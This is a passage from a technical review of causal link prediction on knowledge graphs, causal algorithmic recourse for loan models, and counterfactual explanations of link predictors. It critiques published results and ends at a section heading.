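*CausalLP* tests whether the ratings help the program fill the gaps. Jaimini and colleagues trained each method with and without them, using a technique called FocusE that adjusts the scores during training so that highly rated links count for more. They report the average improvement in MRR from adding the ratings:

| Split | Causal explanation | Causal prediction |
|---|---|---|
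| Random | 43% | 79% |
| Markov-based | 115% | 39% |

These are relative improvements, so 115% means the MRR more than doubled. The paper has charts but no table of the scores themselves. *Influence of Backdoor Paths on Causal Link Prediction*, by Jaimini and colleagues, comes closest to providing one, with a list of scores for causal prediction using the Markov-based split and the same four methods. Before they remove any paths, the average MRR is 0.24 without weights and 0.51 with them, an improvement of about 112%. That is nearly three times the 39% in *CausalLP* and close to its figure for explanation. The gap could come from different settings or from a mix-up of the two tasks in one of the papers.

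The improvement is large by either figure, but it has several possible causes. Strong ratings may mark the most regular patterns, such as a moving object hitting another and pushing it away. Or the weights may help mainly by reducing the influence of the doubtful arrows rated 2, in which case deleting those arrows might work just as well. Training with the ratings shuffled among the arrows would show whether it matters which arrow gets which rating. Jaimini and colleagues don't report results for either the deletion or the shuffling.

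Another problem is that their query, (effect, causedByType, ?, weight), includes the missing link's weight, which rates how responsible the cause was. Someone who does not know the cause cannot know this rating. However, as Jaimini and colleagues describe FocusE, it uses the weights only during training, so the rating may not affect the final ranking.

Adding the types of events and the objects in them to the graph also helped. With the random split and weights, MRR was 33% higher for explanation and 29% higher for prediction than with a graph of only causal links. This supports the idea that ordinary domain knowledge can help complete a causal graph, although the random split may again have let the program read off some answers, this time from the events' types.

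### Adding mediators

*HyperCausalLP* replaces the weights with mediators. In the video with the cube, the link from "cube collides with ball" to "cylinder moves" would have "ball hits cylinder" as its mediator. The four earlier methods cannot use details attached to links, so *HyperCausalLP* uses StarE, a neural network designed for hyper-relational graphs. StarE updates each entity's numbers by passing information along the links and their attached details. A transformer, a type of network common in language models, then ranks the answers.

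The MRR is much higher than for any of the four plain methods, which had no mediators:

| Task and graph | Best plain method | StarE with mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, causal links only | 0.480 (TransE) | 0.711 |
| Explanation, event types added | 0.475 (TransE) | 0.781 |
| Prediction, causal links only | 0.383 (TransE) | 0.706 |
| Prediction, event types added | 0.471 (HolE) | 0.774 |

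For explanation with event types, StarE ranked the correct answer first 69% of the time, compared with 41% for TransE. Jaimini and colleagues tuned the plain methods for each graph but used StarE's published settings, so StarE's lead does not come from extra tuning.

They attribute the improvement to the mediators, but they changed the mediators and the network at the same time. StarE might have beaten the older methods on the same graph without mediators. The tables don't include that run, so they can't show how much each change contributed.

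The abstract gives a far smaller figure, an average improvement of 5.94% in MRR from including mediators. In the tables, StarE's MRR is between 48% and 84% higher than that of the best plain method, and no simple comparison of the listed scores produces 5.94%. The text mentions several "mediator setups", but the tables include only one, so the abstract's figure may come from comparing unlisted versions of StarE. If one of those had no mediators, including them would improve MRR by only about 6%, and most of StarE's lead over the plain methods would be due to the network.

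It is also unclear whether the query given to the program includes the mediator. The formal definition of causal explanation includes it, so a query about why the cylinder moved would also state "ball hits cylinder". That would be a large hint, since the mediator is an effect of the event the program has to identify. An investigator who knows the immediate cause could reasonably ask for the earlier one this way, but it would be unfair to compare the answers with those of methods that had no hint. Elsewhere in the paper, Jaimini and colleagues attach mediators only to "causes" and "causedBy" links. The test uses "causesType" and "causedByType", so by that description its queries would have no mediators.

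They also do not state how they divided the links between training and test. A random split would bring back the leak that the Markov-based split was meant to prevent. StarE's scores could benefit especially from this leak, because StarE passes information along links and can therefore carry an event's type from the cause to the effect.

### Removing backdoor paths

In their study of backdoor paths, Jaimini and colleagues test whether common causes make the scores too high. In their main example, event A causes event H, and event G causes both. If the graph includes G, the program can use the path from A back to G and on to H when it predicts the effect of A. They regard this as confounding and delete such paths from both parts of the cut graphs. Their "sufficient" deletion removes a minimum set, the paths that run through the direct causes of A, while their "maximum" deletion removes every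 backdoor path.

The table shows the MRR for causal prediction with weights, averaged over the three versions of the graph:

| Method | Paths kept | Maximum deletion | Sufficient deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.787 | 0.515 | 0.481 |
| DistMult | 0.430 | 0.313 | 0.333 |
| HolE | 0.490 | 0.310 | 0.256 |
| ComplEx | 0.350 | 0.334 | 0.249 |

Jaimini and colleagues conclude that backdoor paths inflated the MRR by at least 30%. They write that scores were higher with the paths "across the board", but in a few settings without weights, scores rose when the paths were deleted. On the graph with event types and objects, ComplEx's score rose from 0.12 to 0.27 under both deletions, and DistMult's rose from 0.18 to 0.23 under the maximum one.

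Deleting useful training data would be expected to lower scores whether or not the data are confounded. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen links would provide a fair comparison, but the paper does not include this comparison. The smaller deletion also gave the lower average score in seven of the eight comparisons (four with weights and four without). If the paths were inflating the scores, removing all of them should lower the scores at least as much as removing some. Jaimini and colleagues leave this difference to future work.

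This study deletes the paths that run through the common cause and tests how well the program predicts H's type without them. Despite the method's name, this is also not backdoor adjustment, which uses data on the common cause, such as the weather in the ice-cream example. The test does not estimate how A affects H, with or without confounding.

### What a high score is evidence for

A high MRR shows that the program can recover patterns in the annotations. It may have learned, for example, that people often name a collision as the reason an object slides. Someone building a graph could then check the top-ranked suggestions instead of every possible link.

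The embeddings treat a relation's name as an arbitrary label, so they would learn the same numbers and get the same MRR if "causes" were renamed "comes before" throughout the graph. A high MRR is therefore not evidence that the program has found a cause. None of the three studies checks its predictions by removing objects from the simulation, so their scores measure agreement with ratings, which often differ from the results of such tests.

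A link predictor's answer is even weaker evidence about why another model produced its output. Mao and colleagues tested several models that answer questions from the videos. The best judged 54.0% of the answer options correctly, compared with 50.7% for always giving the most common answer and 84.5% for people. These models are now old, but the test illustrates how much this task differs from link prediction. Suppose a video model answers that the cube's entry was responsible for a collision, and the link predictor also ranks "enter" first. They could agree by luck or because both learned the same common pattern. The link-prediction experiments did not examine any video question-answering model.

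These videos are also much simpler than practical settings. In each video, a few objects interact in full view for five seconds. Data Skeptic (2025), a podcast that interviewed Jaimini about *CausalLP* and *HyperCausalLP*, lists healthcare and autonomous driving among the applications. But a patient's symptoms may have causes that nobody recorded, and a link predictor can rank only the candidates already in its graph.

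Researchers at IBM and their colleagues have applied link prediction to causal relations between real events. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Causal Relation Prediction*, by Khatiwada, Shirai and colleagues, compares five embedding methods for adding links to a graph of news events. *Rule-Based Link Prediction over Event-Related Causal Knowledge in Wikidata*, by Shirai, Khatiwada and colleagues, uses rules instead, which are better for explanation because a person can read them. Suppose a program predicts that an earthquake caused a tsunami because it has a rule linking undersea earthquakes to later tsunamis nearby. The rule faithfully explains why the program made that prediction, even if the prediction is wrong and a landslide caused the tsunami.

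## Explaining a classifier through a causal graph

A causal graph of a domain can also help explain a separate model if someone adds the model's prediction to the graph as a variable. This variable's direct causes are the model's inputs, and its equation is the model. To find how a change in the world would affect the prediction, a program intervenes on a domain variable, carries the change through the domain's equations and runs the model on the resulting inputs.

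Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant's income plus twice their savings is at least 120, in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 20 scores 100, so the bank turns them down. The domain graph has an arrow from income to savings, and the joined model looks like this:

```
savings  = 0.3 × income + personal term
score    = income + 2 × savings
decision = approve if score ≥ 120
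```

The first line describes the world and could be wrong, while the other two are exact because they are the bank's own rule. The applicant's savings are 2 more than 0.3 × 60, so their personal term is 2. This term covers everything besides income that affects their savings, such as thrift or a gift.

### Three questions about one rejection

If someone edits only the income on the application and leaves savings at 20, the model approves the loan at an income of 80. If the applicant actually earns more, their savings rise too, and the score becomes:

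```
income + 2 × (0.3 × income + 2) = 1.6 × income + 4
```

This reaches 120 at an income of 72.5, when savings are 23.75.

| Question | What happens to savings | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What income flips the model if only that input changes? | They stay at 20 | 80 |
| What income flips it if the applicant earns more? | They rise to 23.75 | 72.5 |
| Would the applicant repay the loan? | Either | Unknown |

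The figure of 80 explains only the model, so it needs no causal graph, and anyone with access to the model can check it. The figure of 72.5 combines the bank's rule with a claim about how this person saves. Neither figure helps predict whether the applicant will repay. For example, the applicant could reach a score of 120 by borrowing 10 from a relative and depositing it to bring their savings to 30, but they would then have two debts and might be more likely to default.

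Answering the third question requires a variable for repayment in the graph and evidence about what causes repayment. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) adds an outcome variable of this kind, so an applicant's action can change both the features the model uses and the outcome it tries to predict. If many applicants follow the bank's advice, they change the data the bank uses to train its next model. The paper gives conditions under which a bank can efficiently find a policy that stays stable despite this feedback, and tests the method on real and partly simulated data. But it assumes the bank already has a structural causal model of its applicants.

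### Advice as an intervention

Algorithmic recourse means giving people a way to reverse a model's unfavourable decision. Earlier methods searched for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision and offered it as advice. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) instead searched for the intervention that would reverse the decision with the least effort, using a structural causal model to account for its effects on other variables.

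Their loan example has the same form as the one above. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank needs a $25,000 raise to get the loan if the bank balance stays fixed. If people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance.

Ignoring causal links can also produce advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that moves its rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at higher altitude. But the move also lowers the temperature, which may leave the predicted yield unchanged. The researchers prove that advice based on editing a model's inputs is guaranteed to work, in general, only if the variables the person changes don't affect any others.

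They then compared the two approaches on German credit data, using each person's gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. The classifier rated one 32-year-old man, who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, as a risk. The earlier approach's advice was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. For 50 people with bad ratings, the changes the earlier approach recommended were on average 39% larger with one classifier and 65% larger with another, measured relative to each feature's range.

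Karimi and colleagues fitted the causal equations to the data and took them as true. Under those equations, the intervention that takes the least effort cannot take more than the alternatives, so the direction of this result was guaranteed. The comparison estimates how much effort people could save if the equations are right, but nobody followed the advice and applied again to test it.

An intervention in Pearl's sense cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but many real actions don't. Someone who borrows from family to raise their bank balance can still save part of their salary. Karimi and colleagues therefore allow additive interventions, which add an amount to a variable and leave its usual causes in place.

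### When the domain graph is wrong

All causal advice depends on the domain equations. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to 72.5 but moves to a more expensive flat, and their savings stay at 20. Their score is then 112.5, so the bank rejects them again. The explanation was correct that the model would approve anyone with an income of 72.5 and savings of 23.75, but wrong about what would happen to this applicant's savings.

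This is a serious objection to such advice, but it also applies to advice given without a causal graph. Telling the applicant to earn 80 assumes that nothing else will change. If the better-paid job is in an expensive city and savings fall to 15, an income of 80 gives a score of only 110. A causal graph at least makes the assumption explicit, so an applicant who knows about the rent can correct it.

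Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, even with a correct graph, an action that affects other variables can in general be guaranteed to succeed only when the true equations are known.

This problem, which De Lara illustrated with an imaginary drug trial, can also arise in the loan example. If personal terms are spread evenly on both sides of zero and everyone's term changes sign once their income passes 70, the applicant needs an income of 77.5. A study that measured each person at only one income could not detect the sign change.

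Karimi and colleagues propose two ways to give advice that is likely to work when the true equations are unknown. One assumes additive noise and averages over many equations that fit the data. The other drops this assumption and averages over people who share the features that the action cannot affect. In the loan example, the second method ignores the applicant's personal term of 2. If the average term is zero, the average applicant needs an income of 75. The choice depends on what the personal term represents. A lasting habit of thrift will probably still be there at the next application, but a one-off gift may not.

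They tested the methods on a simulated loan model with seven variables, where they knew the true equations. The table shows how often the advice led to approval with three types of classifier:

| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of linear equations | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| One set of nonlinear equations | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
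| Average over similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% |

The averaging methods did better, but they also had a safety margin. They were set to clear the approval threshold by 2.5 standard deviations, whereas the methods with one set of equations were set only to reach it. With logistic regression, the average recommended change rose from about 15% of a feature's range to 18% when averaging over equations, and to 24% when averaging over similar people. Giving the simpler methods a safety margin too would show how much of the improvement came from the margin.

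Every method in this test had the correct graph, and there were no unmeasured confounders. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) studies uncertainty about the graph, which *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* leaves to future work. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still refers to the 2020 definition of the problem, restating it as the previous formulation.

### Necessary and sufficient features

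Recourse helps people who want a different decision, but a regulator may want to know which features were responsible for the decisions a bank has already made. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents a system called LEWIS that gives each feature two main scores. The necessity score applies the probability of necessity to a model's decisions. It is the share of approved applicants the model would have rejected if the feature had a lower value. The sufficiency score is the share of rejected applicants the model would have approved if the feature had a higher value.

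Suppose a model approves 70% of applicants with high savings and 40% of those with low savings, and nothing confounds the two. If higher savings never turn an approval into a rejection, the scores are:

```
necessity   = (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.7 = 0.43
sufficiency = (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.50
```

So higher savings would have been enough to reverse the decision for half of the rejected low savers. When there are confounders, LEWIS uses the causal graph to choose which variables to adjust for. It needs the graph and the model's past inputs and outputs, but not the domain equations or access to the model's internals.

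LEWIS can give a high score to a feature that the model never receives. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that set its prices by the customer's distance from competitors' stores. Its program did not use income, but poorer customers tended to live further from those stores and so paid more. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know this, but a high score for income could mislead an engineer who wants to know which inputs the program used.

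On real data, Galhotra and colleagues could compare the scores only with intuition and earlier studies, because nobody knew the true answers. In their survey *Causality Learning*, Xu, Duong and colleagues (2020) had described this lack of ground truth as a general obstacle to evaluating causal explanations.

Galhotra and colleagues therefore also generated artificial credit data from known equations. LEWIS's scores were close to the true ones, and stayed within 5% of them under moderate violations of the assumption that a higher value never makes the outcome worse. LEWIS also found the least demanding action with at least a 90% chance of success for all 1,000 rejected cases tested.

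These are good results for the calculation, but the artificial data followed the causal graph that LEWIS used, so the test does not measure how quickly the scores go wrong when an arrow is missing or reversed.

In the same test, SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, gave scores near zero to age and sex. These scores are reasonable if the question is only about the model, because neither feature affected its output directly. Galhotra and colleagues present them as a weakness of SHAP because both features affected the output indirectly, through savings and the state of the applicant's bank account.

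### Dividing the credit between cause and effect

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) side with LEWIS in this disagreement. Shapley values are computed by starting from the average prediction, adding a case's feature values one at a time, and averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders. The causal version treats each addition as an intervention, so the features not yet added can change in response.

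In the loan example, suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 15, for a score of 80. The rejected applicant's score is 100, which leaves a difference of 20 points to divide.

If income comes first, setting it to 60 raises expected savings to 18 and the score to 96. Income gets 16 points, and setting savings to 20 adds the other 4. If savings come first, setting them to 20 has no effect on income, so the score rises to 90 and each feature gets 10 points. Averaging the two orders gives the causal Shapley values:

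| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (marginal) Shapley values | 10 | 10 |
| Causal Shapley values | 13 | 7 |
| Causal Shapley values, with causes always added first | 16 | 4 |

The causal value for income consists of a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of 3 through savings. If income and savings were related only through a common cause, such as family wealth, setting income would not change savings, and both causal values would be 10. The model and the data could be the same in both cases, so part of this explanation comes from the graph.

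Heskes and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On one day in October 2012 and another in December, the temperature was about 13°C and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Ordinary Shapley values attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, in much the same way. Causal Shapley values also attributed them partly to the season, since 13°C is cool for October but warm for December.

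They argue that this is closer to how people explain events, because people compare what happened with what is normal. That is plausible, but they did not test it and leave user studies to future work.

They also report an opposing view from Dominik Janzing and colleagues, who distinguish a model's inputs from the features of the world that the inputs record. On this view, intervening on one input leaves the others unchanged, just as typing a different season into the program does not change the temperature in the next field, and the ordinary values are the correct causal explanation of the algorithm. Heskes and colleagues choose not to make this distinction because they want the explanation to include causal links in the world.

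The choice between Janzing's view and the causal values depends on the question, as it does for the two versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared. Janzing's view is more convincing for explaining the model alone. The causal values are useful as long as the reader knows that they include a claim about the weather.

### Planning a sequence of changes

A rejected applicant may have to make several changes, and some combinations are impossible. *CFGs* (Dasgupta, Arias et al., 2024) gives the example of a system that advises a man to change his marital status to single but leaves his relationship status as "husband". The paper's program treats recourse as a planning problem and searches for a series of steps from the rejected application to an acceptable one.

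Each step is either a direct action, which changes one feature, or a causal action, which makes the changes that a causal rule requires. If a direct action breaks a rule, the program makes further changes until the application is consistent again. Users can rule out steps, such as reducing someone's age. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that any path the program returns obeys the rules it was given, so how realistic the path is depends on those rules.

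They applied the program to data on income, credit and cars, and gave an example path for each. Every step in these examples is a direct action, so none shows a causal rule producing a change. The rules may still have excluded other paths, but the paper includes no comparison with a version without them.

Two of the paper's credit paths seem to contradict each other. In an introductory example, an applicant gets a loan by extending the repayment period and then putting money in a new current account. In the results, almost the same two steps take someone from a good credit rating to a bad one. Dasgupta and colleagues explain that the learned rules identified people with good ratings, so the path lists steps to avoid. The path is not good evidence that opening an account makes anyone less likely to repay.

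### What a knowledge graph could add

These methods need little from a causal knowledge graph. In the loan example, an arrow from income to savings with a weight of 0.3 would be enough if the relation is linear and the weight is its coefficient. The graph's ordinary facts could still make the explanations more useful.

One use of a knowledge graph is to record which actions are possible. Karimi and colleagues sort features into three types: those that cannot change, such as race; those that a person can change only through their causes, such as a credit score; and those that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance. A knowledge graph could store these types once for every program that gives loan advice. It could also record that age only increases or that a husband is married, which would supply the constraints that Dasgupta and colleagues write as rules.

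Jaimini and Sheth's two reasons for using a knowledge graph also apply here. The graph's vocabulary could replace a column name such as "status" with "current account balance", and a link from savings to rent could prompt the bank to ask whether the applicant planned to move. LEWIS needs the values of a feature ranked from low to high. If nobody supplies the ranking, LEWIS infers one from the model's outputs. A knowledge graph could instead store a ranking that reflects the world.

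None of these experiments measures the benefit of such facts, because they used causal diagrams, partial orderings or hand-written rules without adding a knowledge graph. A researcher could measure it by running the same method on the same classifier and causal graph, with and without the facts, and counting how many recommendations applicants could carry out in each case.

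## Editing stored facts and running the model again

In the loan example, the causal graph describes the applicant's circumstances, and the bank's model doesn't use it as input. Other models do predict from a knowledge graph, including the link predictors that rank missing causes. Anyone who can run such a model can delete, add or change a stored fact, run the model again and see whether the prediction changes. This is a real intervention on the model, whether or not the fact is true.

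Counterfactual questions are also much easier to answer about such a model than about a driver. If the program uses no random numbers, rerunning it without the fact shows exactly what it would have predicted.

### Deleting an arrow and setting a variable

Suppose a program uses the collision graph to explain a sudden lane change and gives distraction as the likely cause. An engineer deletes the triple (distraction, causes, lane change) and reruns the program, which now gives the slippery road instead. This shows that the program's answer depended on that triple, but deleting it doesn't change how often distracted drivers swerve.

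The intervention do(distraction = none) treats the arrows in almost the opposite way:

| | Deleting the triple | do(distraction = none) |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | What the program reads | The driver's state |
| Arrow from phone use to distraction | Stays | Goes |
| Arrow from distraction to lane change | Goes | Stays |
| What the result describes | The program's answer with one fact missing | Lane changes by attentive drivers |

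The intervention has to keep the second arrow because it is needed to calculate how attentive drivers behave. Deleting that arrow could at most represent a world in which distraction has no effect on lane changes, and editing a file can't remove that effect from the real world.

### Models that read the facts when they predict

A program that looks up facts each time it predicts is the easiest to test:

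1. Run the program and record its top answer and the scores.
2. Change one stored fact and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the same program again.
4. Compare the answers and scores.

Suppose a program uses rules to rank the causes of a crash. A phone record supports distraction with a strength of 0.6, a witness statement supports it with a strength of 0.5, and a frost report supports the slippery road with a strength of 0.45. The program combines rules using a formula called noisy-or, which gives distraction a score of 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

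| Deleted facts | Score for distraction | Top answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | Distraction |
| Phone record | 0.5 | Distraction |
| Witness statement | 0.6 | Distraction |
| Both | 0 | Slippery road |

Someone who deleted one fact at a time and checked only the top answer would conclude that neither fact mattered. The probability of necessity fails in the same way when either of two causes is enough on its own to produce a crash. Looking at the scores helps, but only deleting both facts shows that the answer depends on the pair.

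*Explainable Representations for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs*, a 2023 paper, describes a program that uses two models. The first learns embeddings from the whole graph, and the second predicts how two entities are related from the embeddings of the things they have in common. To explain a prediction, the program deletes one shared item at a time and reruns only the second model. An item is necessary if the prediction changes without it, and sufficient if it gives the same prediction on its own. These reruns take little compute, but the remaining embeddings may still contain information from the deleted item because the first model was trained with that item in the graph.

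A knowledge graph can also guide edits to a model's inputs rather than to the graph's own facts. In *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths*, Pfeifer, Krzyzinski and colleagues (2023) shuffle the values of a model's input features one after another and look for the sequences that change its predictions most. A knowledge graph can supply sequences that make sense in the domain. As with the loan classifier, the result describes how the model depends on its inputs, not on any stored triple.

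### Models that absorbed the facts in training

An embedding model uses triples to set its parameters during training and does not look them up when it predicts, so deleting a triple afterwards has no effect on its predictions. To find out what the model would have predicted without that triple, a researcher has to delete it and train the model again. Doing this for every candidate triple would take too long on a large graph, so most methods estimate the result.

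*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced CRIAGE, a method for finding the single fact whose removal would most change a prediction's score. In the paper's example, a model predicts that Princess Henriette is a parent of Violante of Bavaria, and the most influential fact is that Ferdinand Maria is Violante's father. CRIAGE considers only facts with the same object as the prediction, here Violante. It assumes that removing one of them changes only the object's embedding, and estimates that change from the slope and curvature of the training error.

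Pezeshkpour and colleagues also searched for the fake fact that would do the most damage when added to a graph. In one graph, a single prediction had up to 4.5 million candidates, so they searched the embedding space instead and trained another network to convert the result back into a triple. Adding these facts reduced the share of correct top answers by up to 27.3% on one large graph and 50.7% on another. They also used the method to find errors in a graph, with up to 55% accuracy.

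*Explaining Link Prediction with Kelpie*, by Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, describes a method, Kelpie, that can remove several facts together. To explain why a model predicts that Barack Obama's nationality is American, Kelpie first selects the facts about Obama that connect him most closely to the United States. It then creates a "mimic" of Obama, a new embedding trained on all his facts except the ones under test, while the model's other parameters stay fixed. A second mimic, trained on all his facts, shows how much of the change in the prediction comes from creating a mimic rather than from removing the facts.

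Kelpie searches for two kinds of explanation. A necessary explanation is the smallest set of facts whose removal changes the top answer. A sufficient one is the smallest set that produces the same answer when added to other entities. For example, if adding "president of the USA" to Édith Piaf changes her predicted nationality to American, that fact is sufficient.

Because the mimics are only an approximation, Rossi and colleagues checked the explanations by deleting the facts and retraining the whole model. They took 100 correct predictions from each dataset and counted how many lost first place. These are the results for ComplEx, one of the embedding methods from the causal link-prediction experiments:

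| Method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie, several facts | 59 | 98 | 96 |
| An earlier method, one fact | 34 | 75 | 81 |
| CRIAGE, one fact | 9 | 18 | 5 |

Much of Kelpie's lead comes from deleting more facts. Its explanations for ComplEx averaged between 2.3 and 3.8 facts on these datasets, and a version limited to one fact did about as well as the best earlier method. *eXpath* (2024) reports a similar difference. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, deleting Kelpie's explanations reduced the share of correct top answers by an average of 50% with one fact and 69% with four. Many predictions evidently have more than one supporting fact, just as distraction had two pieces of evidence.

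In *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) tested Kelpie again with ComplEx on FB15k-237. Deleting the facts in Kelpie's explanations and retraining the model changed the top answer for 28% of 50 predictions, compared with 59% in the earlier test. For CRIAGE, the figure was 4%. The samples are small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Kelpie's two results, which probably depend on how each team trained its model and chose its predictions. Retraining from different random numbers can also change an answer, even when no facts are deleted. Neither table includes retraining on the unchanged graph, which would show how often this happens.

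Lonardi and colleagues also argue that a prediction can have several equally good explanations. For example, removing one fact might move the correct answer from 1st to 16th place, while removing two moves it to 31st. The first explanation is shorter, but the second has a larger effect. If a program returns only one of them, the user can't see that the other was left out.

Kelpie's explanations of birthplace predictions show how far a model explanation can be from a domain explanation. The model correctly predicted where people in YAGO3-10 were born, and Kelpie generally traced the predictions to the football team each person played for. Playing for a city's team does not cause someone to have been born there. But Rossi and colleagues found that footballers in the dataset were born in their team's city unusually often, and that the dataset contained little other personal information, so the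 team helped predict the birthplace. The explanations are valuable for identifying this bias in the data, but they don't explain why anyone was born in a particular city.

### Adding a hypothetical fact

Deleting facts can only show which facts already in the graph a prediction depends on. *Additive Counterfactuals for Explaining Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2024) presents Imagine, which looks for missing facts that would change a prediction if added. It uses a summary of the graph to find plausible additions and, like Kelpie, estimates their effects by training substitute embeddings.

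*Counterfactual Reasoning with Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zellinger, Stephan and Roth, 2024) examines what else would change if a fact were added to the graph. In its benchmark, CFKGR, a premise might be that Elvis Presley was a citizen of Denmark. The model should then treat it as true that he spoke Danish, and still treat unrelated facts about other people as true. The correct answers come from rules that a program found in the graph. Each rule infers a third fact from two others.

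The COULDD method tries to get an embedding model to accept the premise by training it further on the premise and a random sample of real facts. Training stops as soon as the model classifies the premise as true, or after 20 steps, to disturb the other embeddings as little as possible. On the medium-sized dataset, this raised the best embedding model's accuracy from 13% to 44% on facts that should change, but its score on facts that should stay the same fell from 71 to 67 out of 100. GPT-3.5, an older language model, got 52% of the changes right but scored only 42 on the facts that should stay the same.

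These scores measure agreement with the rules, which often differ from what people expect. When Zellinger and colleagues showed 306 of the inferences to annotators, the majority agreed with the rule in only 58.2% of cases. A rule that links citizenship to language can be reliable for real citizens, who mostly grew up in the country, but wrong about a singer from Mississippi who is hypothetically a Danish citizen. The benchmark also leaves out facts that the premise would make false, because the rules only add facts. For example, if Paris were the capital of Japan, Tokyo presumably would not be.

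Chang, Cai and Li (2023) use "counterfactual" in another sense in *Knowledge Graph Completion with Counterfactual Augmentation*. They ask whether a relation would still exist if its entities had different neighbours, estimate the answer from similar pairs of entities, and use it as extra training data. This can make a link predictor more accurate, but it doesn't test what an existing prediction depends on.

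### Making a named alternative win

People who ask why a model predicted one thing often have a particular alternative in mind. In *From Explanations to Interventions*, Yu and Ha (2026) therefore count an edit as successful only if a named alternative becomes the top prediction. This is much harder than just changing the top prediction. When they edited interaction records only to change it, the candidate originally ranked second replaced it in 44.3% of the cases where the answer changed, and the candidate ranked tenth did so in 1.4%.

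Yu and Ha study graphs in which every fact has a timestamp. They use their own predictor, LiFTER, on four datasets of interactions, such as which track a listener played next, and TLogic, a rule-based program, on two datasets of political events. Both programs predict from past facts and can produce a trace, a record of the rules and facts that contributed to each score.

The trace supplies two kinds of information. For the original answer, it lists the facts that raised the score, which are candidates for deletion or a change of date. For the alternative, it can identify rules that almost applied and what they lacked. Suppose TLogic has followed a rule as far as a certain minister and needs a "consult" relation from that minister to the alternative. The search can then propose exactly this fact:

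```
(minister, consult, alternative, day before the prediction)
```

It can also propose replacing an existing fact's object, relation or date to make the fact fit. Without the trace, a program has to guess which of many combinations of entities, relations and times might help.

The search keeps up to 32 of the most promising edits and reruns the predictor with each one. It then tries pairs of the eight best and returns a successful change with the fewest edits. The reruns are necessary because the ranking of edits is only a heuristic. A new fact can complete one rule and stop another from applying, or help a third candidate more than the intended alternative. The alternative may also overtake the original answer without ranking first.

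To test the value of the trace, Yu and Ha compared it with a method that built edits from past events, the query and the alternative without looking at the rules. Both methods could propose up to 32 edits and used the same search afterwards. For each dataset, the researchers took 100 predictions and tried to reach the candidates originally ranked 2nd, 5th and 10th:

| Dataset | Success without the trace | Success with the trace |
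|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.7% | 22.3% |
| Reddit | 7.7% | 34.3% |
| MOOC (online courses) | 33.7% | 68.3% |
| LastFM (music) | 28.3% | 50.3% |
| ICEWS14 (political events) | 14.7% | 74.7% |
| ICEWS18 (political events) | 8.0% | 91.3% |

The improvement was 13.7 to 34.7 percentage points on the interaction datasets, and 60.0 and 83.3 points on the two political ones. With only four proposals allowed, the trace made results on LastFM slightly worse (7.7% compared with 10.3%) because the ranking left out useful edits.

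The political datasets also show that an explanation of the original answer is little help to someone who wants a different one. In a separate test, edits based only on the trace of the original answer produced the alternative 3.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for edits based only on what the alternative lacked and 74.8% for edits based on both.

The method without the trace is a weak baseline, and Yu and Ha leave comparisons with stronger targeted searches to future work. They also compared their search with a greedy one that received the same candidate edits, including those from the trace, and reran the predictor on every candidate before choosing. The greedy search succeeded more often on all six datasets. On the interaction datasets, the trace-guided search achieved 86% to 94% of the greedy search's success rate with 75% to 80% fewer runs. So the trace helps construct edits and saves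 time, but using it to rank edits is less accurate than testing them all.

### Successful edits that could not have happened

A successful rerun shows that the model would give the other answer if the record were different, but it isn't evidence that the record could have been different in that way. Yu and Ha tested this by keeping only edits where the combination of entities they introduced had occurred before, which left 338 of the 1,039 successful results (32.5%). A fresh search under this stricter condition might have found other edits, and an event without precedent can still be plausible, but the drop is large enough that a user should ask whether a proposed edit makes sense.

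In one case from the political data, TLogic had to predict whom Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, would consult on 28 September 2018. It ranked South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, first and the correct answer, Benjamin Netanyahu, ninth. The graph included the fact that, on 24 September, Netanyahu had expressed an intention to meet al-Sisi. Changing the date of that fact to 27 September put Netanyahu first, but changing it to the 25th or 26th left him ninth.

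These reruns show that TLogic's answer depends on the date of that fact, and on which day the answer changes, but they don't establish that the leaders would have been more likely to consult if Netanyahu had spoken three days later. According to press reports that Yu and Ha cite, the two had in fact met on the night of the 26th.

Other single edits might also have put Netanyahu first. *Navigating Explanatory Multiverse Through Counterfactual Path Geometry* (2023) warns that a prediction can have so many counterfactual explanations that they overwhelm the reader. Showing only one avoids this, but the reader may then mistake that edit for the reason behind the prediction, when it is one of several ways to change it.

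### Trying the edit in a simulator

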